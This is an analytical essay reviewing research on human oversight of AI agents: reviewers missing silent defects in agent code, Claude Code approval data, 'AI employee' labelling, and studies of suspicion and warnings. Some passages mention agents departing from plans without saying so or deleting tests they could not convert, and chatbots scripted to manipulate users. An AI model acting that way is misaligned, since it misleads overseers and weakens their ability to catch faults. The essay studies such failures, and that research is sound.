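Researchers first thought people missed rare targets because they became more willing to answer that nothing was there. Eye tracking later showed that searchers often never look directly at the rare target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose mind wandering as a simpler cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They asked people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses of 60 participants, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets. The participants did the task at home and reported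 their own lapses, so the estimate is rough, but it fits what Bainbridge wrote about displays on which little happens.

Wolfe and colleagues also tested seven changes to the task as possible remedies, including adding a second searcher and forcing slower responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, though false alarms also rose.

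These results apply to agents only by analogy. Unlike someone looking for a T among Ls, the budget manager doesn't know what the next fault will look like, which probably makes her task harder. But she can reason about where a budget is likely to go wrong, which isn't possible with a screen full of Ls.

### What programmers miss in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this problem for AI agents. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and several described something like complacency. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another recalled an AI system citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it".

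The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. All knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves intermediate. In each task, they asked a coding agent to write a function. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct, two contained a silent defect and two failed visibly. Participants could hand in their code only after it passed a set of automatic checks. Code with a silent defect passed these checks, while the visibly faulty code failed and came with a comment pointing out the problem. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

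In one task, the agent's function was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not have revealed the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen it at once, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The researchers also traced how far each review got:

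| Where the review ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
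| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Most of these people still checked the agent's work. In 37 of the 43 failures, they did something beyond the required checks. But in 29 of the 43, they never tested anything specific to the task, so they had little chance of finding the defect. This looks more like automation bias than complacency, since they relied on passing checks instead of looking for defects themselves. One participant ran the tests and the required checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to review its own code or write its own tests, so they left it to the agent to decide what might be wrong.

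Participants usually did not realize they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Asking overseers whether they are sure will therefore not identify the reviews that need a second look. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference in time spent looking was smaller.

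More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they support Bainbridge's argument that a supervisor needs to know how to do the work.

### How long does a warning last?

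Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first-round solutions had done. About the same share of people made additional checks in both rounds (92% and 91%), but in the second their checks were better aimed and they understood the results more often. One participant who had failed a task without realising it concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. This was a kind of suspicion, but of the experimenters rather than the agent. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant saw their results and there was no comparison group.

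Dissanayake and colleagues looked at what happened after a visible failure, which might be expected to have a similar effect. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. If the difference is real, a single success was enough to remove the doubt the failure had created. An overseer who catches a bad mistake would then be careful with the next task and back to normal by the one after.

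The 11 tasks came from only six people, so one or two weak programmers could have produced most of the gap. Three more fixes would have raised the group's rate from 9% to 36%. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its overall rate of 40% after a visible failure implies 14 fixes, but the two groups have 13 between them. One more fix in the smaller group would have doubled its rate.

The drop also seems too large. When participants met a silent defect before that round's visible failure, they fixed it 39% of the time. If a warning had merely worn off, the six people should have returned to roughly that rate, and there is no obvious reason for them to fall to 9%. Chance probably contributed, and the particular tasks they received may have too, since the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty,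 but they call the finding suggestive and recommend a larger study. Across all silent defects, a visible failure earlier in the round made no difference.

### Complacency or a better method?

In real work, people choose how to supervise an agent, and they may have good reasons for watching it less. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers said they oversaw agents in four ways. They set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result.

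The developers rarely watched the agent run, and most did no more than glance at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the work had already been divided into small pieces, which the agent finished quickly and which were easy to test afterwards. If so, the developers had moved their effort to the planning stage, where mistakes are easier to correct. They also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

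Some of their shortcuts are harder to defend. Developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. Trusting the tests would have let through every silent defect in the programming experiment, and the plan is misleading when an agent departs from it without saying so, as in the corner-cutting Zhang documented. The reason for not watching may also have weakened since 2025, because people now leave agents running for hours on large tasks.

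Usage data shows a similar shift on a larger scale. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

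The first pair of numbers looks like complacency, but the second suggests the opposite, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. Anthropic interprets the two together as a change of strategy, according to the technology news site The Decoder. New users who approve each step can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

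That is plausible, but the numbers aren't enough to establish it. If refusing a request doesn't count as an interruption, new users may have been stopping the agent far more often than 5% of the time, and total intervention could have fallen with experience even though interruptions rose. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste. People who have used a product 750 times are also likely to be the ones it worked well for. Most importantly, neither figure shows whether users interrupted at the right moments.

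Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

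Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these figures, since it was announcing an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands and would replace most permission requests. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Even so, 5% is very low, close to the 3% of all permission requests that ordinary users refuse. If the testers refused safe requests at that 3% rate throughout, their sensitivity (*d′*) fell from about 0.9 to about 0.2, and late in a session they could barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe requests, so it is also possible that they had become less willing to refuse anything.

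The 97% approval rate for requests proves little by itself, because most commands are presumably harmless and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. It is more informative alongside the same announcement's report that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. So users haven't stopped exercising judgment, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also put a lot of effort into plans.

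Both readings are probably right about different parts of the job. Experienced users seem to have moved their attention to plans and to moments when something looks wrong, which may well be more useful than approving hundreds of commands. But there is good evidence that they are complacent about the commands they still approve one at a time. This shift also affects which failures they will catch. Someone who reads the plan carefully has a good chance of noticing that the agent misunderstood the instruction, but much less chance of noticing that it followed a sound plan and then deleted a test it couldn't convert.

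### Does complacency need a partner stance?

Complacency can evidently arise without a partner stance, in which people treat an agent as a trusted colleague. The participants in the flight simulator were supervising four meters and a warning light, and Bainbridge's operators were watching industrial controls. Neither group had reason to credit these machines with good intentions, and the simulator participants knew that their machine was unreliable. In visual search, people miss most of the very rare targets even though there is no machine to trust.

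A suspect stance may not prevent this either. Airport security officially treats any bag as one that could contain a weapon. Yet screeners for the US Transportation Security Administration, like trained radiologists, miss targets more often when those targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The comparison is imperfect, because the official suspicion is of passengers, not a machine, and an individual screener may privately expect every bag to be harmless. But if a suspicious job description were enough to keep people alert, screeners should miss fewer rare targets.

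An agent's good record could also cause both the partner stance and the drop in checking. A manager whose agent has drafted good budgets for a year may come to think of it as a colleague and check it less. A survey would then find that people who regard their agents as partners check them less, even if the stance itself had no effect.

The overseer's stance may still matter. A clean record should reassure a suspicious overseer less, so she might take longer to relax than someone who expects only honest mistakes. But she might relax just as quickly once other work competes for her time. The experiments on complacency cannot settle this, because the researchers did not vary what participants assumed about the machine's aims.

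## Does calling an agent a colleague change what reviewers catch?

Calling an AI agent a colleague seems to make no difference to how many errors most managers catch. Wiles and colleagues gave 813 managers the same faulty documents and varied only what they said about the author. Managers told that the author was an AI employee caught about as many errors as those told it was an AI tool or a human subordinate. The label mattered only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Most press coverage has focused on this exception and overstates the evidence for it.

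### The experiment

The researchers recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. Everyone also checked a short document for errors to set an individual baseline. About a week later, 857 came back for the experiment. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

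Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026) gives two examples of the planted errors. One budget document promised that a contract would cut costs while the attached spreadsheet showed costs going up, and a description of an entry-level job asked for more than ten years' experience. A careful reader could find both errors by reading the documents. The experiment is therefore evidence about honest errors, but not about whether a label affects how well people detect an agent that hides something.

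The three introductions differed in more than the author's name. Managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool they had recently started using. Those in the AI employee group read that the documents were drafted by ALEX-3, which had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The third group read much the same about Alex, a human who had come from a similar job elsewhere. A difference between the tool and ALEX-3 could therefore come from the word "employee", from who did the drafting or from six months of apparently satisfactory service. The human Alex is a useful comparison because Alex had also reported to the managers for six months.

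The labels made no detectable difference to the managers' average review scores, which were 0.48 in all three groups on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with the tool label, the AI employee label changed scores by an estimated −0.003 (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to 0.03), which rules out a large average effect but not a small one. Most managers had noticed the label, since 76% of the tool group and 89% of the AI employee group could correctly name the author afterwards.

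### What the review score measures

The score is called F1, and it combines two others:

precision = real errors flagged / all passages flagged

recall = real errors flagged / all errors in the documents

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that a set of budgets contains 20 errors and three managers review it.

| | Passages flagged | Real errors among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
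|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Manager B | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Manager C | 14 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

B scores lower than A because she missed one more error. C caught as many errors as A, but he also flagged four more sound passages. Press accounts and the paper's abstract describe a fall in F1 as a fall in errors caught. Strictly, recall measures errors caught, and F1 can fall while recall stays the same.

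Managers who flagged nothing have no F1 score, and the researchers could score only 713 of the 813 managers. The scores therefore leave out managers who gave up on the review, which is about the worst way to fail at it. However, the share of managers who submitted nothing did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Managers who already have AI colleagues

The results differ for managers whose companies list AI agents on their org charts. In the table, the figures for the other two labels are the tool group's averages plus the effects that Wiles and colleagues estimated for each label.

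| Managers at companies with AI agents on the chart | AI tool | AI employee (ALEX-3) | Human employee (Alex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for a second review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | None |

F1 was about 7 points lower (roughly 16% in relative terms) with ALEX-3 as the author than with an AI tool. The human's work got the best review only in this subgroup. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports more generally that managers inspected human work most carefully, but the averages for the whole sample don't show this.

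Precision also fell, from about 70% to 62%. For every 100 planted errors, these averages mean that managers caught 37 and raised 16 false alarms for the tool, compared with 30 caught and 18 false alarms for ALEX-3. If managers had only been more reluctant to flag passages for ALEX-3, they would have flagged fewer real errors but also fewer sound passages, and precision should have risen. The drop in both recall and precision looks more like managers were worse at telling errors from sound passages, as one would expect if they read less carefully. The precision estimate is noisy, though, so this is only a hint.

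When managers could ask for a second review without penalty, nearly everyone did, so the researchers tied the request to a gain or loss of tickets. A manager who asked gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. Kropp, one of the researchers, called the extra requests "passing the buck" in an interview with Rogelberg (2026) for *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. But most managers had caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking was often the right decision. In this subgroup, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work made the choice that fitted their own performance about 17 percentage points more often than managers who reviewed the tool's work.

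A second review could make up for the weaker first one. Suppose the second reviewer catches 37% of what the first one missed. With the tool label, the first reviewer catches 37% of errors and asks for help half the time, so together they catch 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.63 × 0.37, or 49%. With ALEX-3, the first reviewer catches 30% and asks for help 72% of the time, so together they catch 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70 × 0.37, which is also 49%. The company gets the same quality but pays for more reviewing. If the label also lowers the second reviewer's catch rate to 30%, the total for ALEX-3 falls to 45%. These totals are optimistic, because the errors that one person misses are probably harder for the next person to find. According to the blogger Ragnar Heil's account of the paper's latest version, Wiles and colleagues did not observe any later review, so the experiment doesn't show whether the final documents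 would have been worse.

### How solid is the exception?

The subgroup is small, with about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label, if managers from companies with AI agents on the org chart returned at the same rate as everyone else. The AI employee label lowered F1 by an estimated 8.4 points more in these companies than in others, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point to 16. A replication could plausibly find almost no difference between the two groups of companies, or one twice as large.

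It is also unclear whether the researchers planned this comparison. Heil notes that it was not the main subgroup comparison in their pre-registration. The public part of Bedard's trial registration mentions the managers' field, how often they review work and how often they use AI, but not organisation charts. The more ways a sample can be divided, the more likely it is that one of them will show a difference by chance.

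However, the results for review quality, second reviews and responsibility all point in the same direction. The second-review result is also fairly strong, since a gap that large between the two kinds of company would arise by chance about four times in 1,000 if the label had the same effect in both. The shifts in responsibility are less certain and are statistically significant only at the looser 10% threshold.

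The researchers assigned the labels at random, but companies decided whether to put AI agents on their charts. Those that did were larger, and their managers were more junior on average. Wiles and colleagues tested company size, the technology industry and daily use of AI as alternative explanations, and none produced the same pattern, but something they didn't measure could still be responsible. Managers with AI agents on the chart were more likely to report that their company presents AI as a teammate (51% against 24%), but also that it presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%) and that it discourages the use of AI (18% against 9%). Perhaps large companies send mixed messages, or perhaps some people tick "yes" to most things in a survey. We can't conclude that adding an agent to the chart would make a company's managers careless.

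My best reading would be that the label probably does weaken review in some workplaces, by an amount nobody yet knows.

 It would take a larger study to pin that amount down, ideally one that assigns AI agents to the chart at random.

### One result, several percentages

Accounts differ on the size of the effect. The March 2026 draft and HCAMag's report on a July version both give 16%, while Heil gives 17% for the latest version. A summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues' Harvard Business Review article, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), gives 18% fewer errors identified. Recall in the March draft fell by 19%, from 37% to 30%, so some of the variation may come from accounts using different measures, F1 or recall. The differences hardly matter because the estimate is so uncertain.

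A much more important problem is that the summary attaches the 18% to a study of more than 1,200 managers without mentioning the subgroup it describes. Rogelberg omits the subgroup too, so a reader of either would think that the label made managers in general less careful. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, does explain that the stated author made little difference overall.

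Rogelberg also reports that participants who were given an AI employee worried more about being replaced. State of Brand links the same figure to how company leaders talk about AI instead. In the March draft, the label itself had no detectable effect on job insecurity. It also did not make managers more eager to adopt AI, although companies give that as one reason for using the label.

### Teammates in other experiments

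An older experiment suggests that sharing a team name with a computer has little effect by itself. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon had 56 people work on a problem with a computer. Participants who believed that they and the computer depended on each other came to see it as a teammate, thought its information was better and conformed to it more. Those who only shared a team identity with the computer did not. This fits the idea that calling an agent an "AI employee" means little until a company acts on it. However, the computers of 1996 were far simpler than today's agents, and the participants were not looking for errors.

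Conforming to a partner is useful when the partner is right, but it is risky for an overseer, who may accept an agent's wrong figures as readily as its correct ones.

*What's in a Name?* (2026), a paper in the journal *Human Factors*, compares three roles for an AI system (teammate, support and tool), none of which casts it as a suspect. It examines whether these roles affect how well people accept the system, and whether they do so by changing how much agency and conscious experience people attribute to it. Acceptance is different from error detection, since a manager may be glad to work with an agent and still read its budgets closely.

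### What partnership has to offer

Reviewing finished documents is an unfavourable test of partnership, because managers could not ask ALEX-3 a question, explain what they wanted or correct it halfway through. Research on human teams finds that most of the benefits of teamwork come from those exchanges. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) summarises how team members give each other feedback as they work, combine different skills and notice each other's blind spots. They also need to know who has which knowledge and when to call on it. A manager does something similar when she tells her agent what "committed spending" means.

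Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested AI in a collaborative role with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Participants spent a day developing products for real needs in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, researchers leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones. People who used AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background, and they reported more positive emotions.

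This is good evidence that AI can do some of what a human teammate does, but we can learn little from it about what happens when people *regard* AI as one. The researchers varied whether participants had access to AI, not what it was called, and "teammate" is their interpretation of the results. They also measured the quality of proposals, not whether participants caught the AI's mistakes. The finding most relevant to oversight is that AI helped mainly by improving the ideas people started with. It did little to improve how accurately they chose among those ideas, and choosing is the part of the job closest to reviewing.

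Fuller (2026) argues in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* that companies should treat agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits, regular evaluation and humans responsible for oversight. This is advice rather than experimental evidence, but it conflicts with the ALEX-3 results less than it seems to, because ALEX-3 had a name, a manager and a place on the organization chart, but its introduction did not mention evaluations or limits. A company could adopt the management practices and the name separately, and the two might well have opposite effects on review.

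### Whose mistake is it?

Wiles and colleagues propose that calling an agent a colleague makes managers feel less responsible for mistakes in the drafts they review. As with the spreadsheet called Steve, a mistake seems to belong to whoever wrote the draft.

On its own, this would predict careless review of the human Alex's work too, but the managers reviewed that work at least as well as the tool's. Wiles suggests in The Star that people who manage humans tend to see a subordinate's mistake as their own too, whereas they can blame an AI employee's mistake on the technology team or on the executives who wanted AI employees.

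HCAMag gives a slightly different explanation, that managers assume their company would not have assigned them a bad AI employee, which is trust in the company's judgment rather than a loss of responsibility. The requests for second reviews count against this explanation, because a manager who thought ALEX-3 was reliable would have little reason to risk tickets on another check. Wiles makes a similar point, describing the attitude as "it's already not my job".

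A manager might also check less even if she is not confused about who is responsible. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a rational worker who decides how much to delegate and verify, and whose incentives may not match the institution's goals. In the model, tiny differences in the ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. A change in how responsible a manager feels could have a similar all-or-nothing effect. In the earlier example, checking a budget line saved the department $14 on average. If a manager counts only the share for which she feels responsible, a fall from 51% to 42% lowers the value of a check from about $7.10 to $5.90. If checking takes effort she values at $6.50, she stops altogether, while a manager who values that effort at $5 keeps checking. If the company does blame its technology team for an agent's errors, stopping would be a sensible response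 to its rules.

The existing data can't separate these explanations. The managers divided up responsibility only after the review, so those who had skimmed the documents may have decided afterwards that the errors weren't theirs. The researchers also did not vary responsibility itself. The most direct test would be to tell half of the reviewers in each group that they will personally answer for any error that gets through. If felt responsibility is the cause, these reviewers should check ALEX-3's work as carefully as the tool's. If the gap remains, it probably has another cause.

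Researchers could also show managers ALEX-3's track record. A poor record should make managers more careful if they had been trusting the company's choice of agent, but it should matter less if they think the errors are someone else's responsibility. Recording how long managers spend on each document, and whether they open the supporting spreadsheet, would show whether they are putting in less effort or looking in the wrong place.

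To compare the partner and suspect stances, the experiment would need a fourth group that reads that ALEX-3 may have its own reasons for getting a budget approved. It would also need some errors that ALEX-3 appears to have covered up.

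## Does suspicion find more faults or only raise more alarms?

The closest evidence on the suspect stance comes from studies of lie detection, studies of auditors, and recent experiments in which researchers warned people about an AI system. In most of these studies, suspicion makes people more likely to raise an alarm but barely changes how well they tell faulty work from sound work, so they reject more of both. Warnings work better when they also specify where to look.

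### Spotting liars

Psychologists have studied suspicion longest in lie detection. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports covering 24,483 judges, most of whom watched recordings of strangers and decided on the spot who was lying. A typical statement lasted 52 seconds. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, so they tended to believe what they heard.

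In the budget example, the manager's sensitivity (*d′*) was 2. The average judge in these studies scored 0.24. At that level, a judge suspicious enough to catch 90% of the lies would also disbelieve about 85% of the truths.

Bond and DePaulo also found that judges usually disbelieved more of the truths in studies where they caught more of the lies. The studies therefore differed mostly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

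One of their comparisons resembles the partner stance. People rated a speaker as more truthful when they were talking with the speaker than when they were only observing. But across the 11 studies that compared the two positions directly, how well people told lies from truths did not differ significantly. Taking part in the conversation seems to have changed little except people's threshold for calling a statement a lie.

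The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the leaning towards belief with truth-default theory. People presume that others are honest, usually without thinking about it, until something such as an obvious motive or a contradictory fact makes them doubt it. The presumption persists because most statements are true. If two statements in 100 are lies, somebody who believes everything is right 98% of the time but catches no lies, while Bond and DePaulo's average judge would be right about 61% of the time.

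Suspicious people also tend to look for the wrong evidence. Levine (2018) describes how people across cultures believe that liars give themselves away, for instance by avoiding eye contact. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) pooled studies of the cues people use to judge deception and found that they strongly associate it with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). An overseer who expects deceit could similarly mistake an AI agent's clumsy work for dishonesty and its fluent work for honesty, even though language models produce fluent text easily.

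### Detectives

Police investigators come closest in this research to having a standing suspect stance. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario videos of eight suspects, four guilty and four innocent, denying a crime. Forty students did the same task, half of them after training in how to spot deception. The researchers told the investigators that between a quarter and three-quarters of the suspects were lying, so calling every suspect a liar contradicted the instructions.

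Training and experience made people more likely to answer "lying" but no better at telling the guilty from the innocent. The investigators were also more confident in their answers than either group of students. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) explain that the suspects were volunteers who had committed mock crimes or none, and that in the earlier study that produced the videos, students who learned a common police method for detecting deception became less accurate and more confident.

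Nobody assigned these investigators to be suspicious, and suspicious people may be more likely to join the police. Bond and DePaulo's larger comparison supports the finding about accuracy. Across 20 comparisons, professionals such as police officers, judges and auditors were no more accurate than laypeople. It is less clear that professionals are more suspicious. They believed speakers less often across the whole literature, but the gap was not significant when both groups judged the same statements.

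### A budget is not a face

These results count less against the suspect stance because overseeing an agent differs from watching a suspect on video. A judge in a lie-detection study sees and hears someone for under a minute and can't investigate, so suspicion can only change the judge's answer. The budget manager can open the ledger, whose figures don't depend on how honest the agent's memo sounded.

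People find real lies in much the same way. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2002 study in which people described how they had discovered a lie. They rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved while telling it. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, with the help of physical evidence or a third party.

The lie-detection figures therefore apply when an overseer reads an agent's explanation and judges whether it sounds true. They are much less informative about an overseer who compares the explanation with something else. But an overseer who has an artefact to check may not check it properly. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied could run any test they liked, and when they missed a defect, they had usually run no test specific to the task.

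### What auditors assume about their clients

Auditors have long argued about what to assume before they start checking a company's documents. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Can you doubt and distrust and still do your job?*, audits until the late 1930s relied openly on trust in a company's management. Auditors then moved to "trust but verify". The debate is now between neutral scepticism, in which the auditor assumes neither honesty nor dishonesty, and presumptive doubt, in which the auditor assumes some dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise. Presumptive doubt is close to a suspect stance, though it is directed at managers rather than AI agents.

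The accounting researcher Mark Nelson leaned towards presumptive doubt in an influential 2009 review. He defined sceptical auditors as those whose judgments reflect a heightened view of the risk that a statement is wrong, given the evidence they have. They therefore need more evidence before they accept it. This is almost a definition of a low alarm threshold, and Nelson accepted that too much scepticism could make audits needlessly expensive.

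Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, tested which kind of scepticism, neutrality or presumptive doubt, better predicts what auditors do. They studied 96 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms in the Netherlands. They used the Hurtt scale, which measures traits such as a questioning mind and a willingness to suspend judgment, as a measure of neutrality. They used reversed scores from a questionnaire on how much a person trusts people in general as a measure of presumptive doubt. The auditors judged cases in which the client's internal controls made errors or fraud more or less likely.

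General distrust predicted sceptical judgments and decisions better than the Hurtt scale did, especially when the client was riskier. The researchers took this as support for presumptive doubt, because auditing standards call for more scepticism when risk is higher. But they measured how sceptical the judgments were, not whether they were correct. An auditor who doubted every client would score well even if every client were honest. The study is good evidence that distrustful auditors have a lower threshold, but it doesn't measure their sensitivity. The link with risk is more encouraging, since it is at least sensible to doubt riskier clients more.

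The same problem affects a negotiation experiment summarised by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). More sceptical auditors were more conservative and stood firmer against management, but that is better only if management was wrong.

An earlier study suggests that distrust and close checking don't always go together. In *A Study of Auditors' Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship to Skeptical Judgments*, Quadackers (2009) found that senior auditors trusted people more than junior ones did, yet partners, the most senior of all, made the most sceptical judgments. Quadackers suggests that they compensate for their trust. If so, an experienced overseer could trust an agent and still check it as closely as anyone, as the manager with an "intern" does.

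Quadackers also cites a 2001 study of fraud cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The auditors' failings included too little scepticism in 60% of the cases and too little evidence in 80%. Both figures rest on judgments made in hindsight, and the categories overlap, but feeling more doubt would not by itself have given the auditors the evidence they lacked.

### Telling people that a chatbot is manipulative

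At least one study has assigned people something very like a suspect stance towards AI. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) asked 310 people to try out a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. They told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, a second that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. The chatbots were the same across all three groups.

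People who believed that the chatbot cared about them perceived it as more trustworthy and more effective. The researchers planted no faults in the advice, so the study can't show whether the wary group would have been better at catching faults.

Telling people that an AI is manipulative may not make them suspicious of it. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of participants told that a chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. Liu suggested that the negative description prompted people to form their own opinion instead. The chatbots were also primitive, since half of the participants used one built on GPT-3 and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s.

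### General warnings

Someone who rejects everything catches every fault but also rejects all the correct output. Experiments on warnings should therefore measure both the errors people catch and the correct output they leave alone, but few report both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes counting both a rule for testing people who work with AI.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on AI systems that give plausible but false answers. It distinguishes scepticism (thinking an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). General warnings that an AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. One such warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general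 but did not reduce the influence of the false claims they read.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a much larger experiment, found a similar split. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI system designed to flatter them. Labels that disclosed the flattery made people see the system as less objective, but had limited effect on how far they followed its advice. In a smaller study, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a chatbot gave people bad advice on computer security. Most of the participants who distrusted it still followed at least some of the bad advice, and one who wanted better reasons from it went on to choose a short password based on a name.

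In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that disclosed an AI agent's manipulative tactics reduced how far the agent shifted people's beliefs. It also lowered their trust in the agent's good intentions, from an average rating of 5.0 to 3.5. But participants in both groups faced a manipulative agent, so someone who had stopped listening to AI altogether would have done just as well. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the interface made people better at detecting manipulation or only quicker to suspect it.

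### Warnings that say where to look

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared a general briefing beforehand with warnings given when manipulation was detected. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them at set points. For example, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour. Some participants read a briefing on five kinds of manipulation before they started. Others had a cartoon dog on screen that barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation. A control group had neither.

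Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative messages. The briefing on what kinds of trick to expect didn't change this, nor did it significantly reduce how often they followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions.

The barking dog reduced acceptance of manipulative suggestions from 71.7% in the control group to 53.7%. The researchers had expected the version that made people type a reply to each warning to work best, but its rate of 63.0% was not significantly different from the control group's. With about 30 people in each group, the exact ranking is uncertain. The percentages cover only manipulative suggestions, so participants may also have turned down more honest ones.

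*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) reports a small experiment with both measurements. Participants answered questions with help from an AI system that looks up documents before it responds. Some of its responses contained hallucinations (invented material). Participants saw no warning, a standard warning or one tailored to the response. The table gives the share of participants' answers that were correct.

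| Invented material in the AI's response | No warning | Standard warning | Tailored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| A little | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| A lot | 56% | 69% | 81% |

The lower two rows roughly show how well people detected faults, and the top row shows how much the warnings hurt accuracy on sound responses. Both warnings helped people with faulty responses, and the standard warning seems to have slightly lowered accuracy on sound ones. But every percentage in the table is consistent with a group of 36 answers, and if the groups were that size, the drop from 100% to 97% is a single wrong answer.

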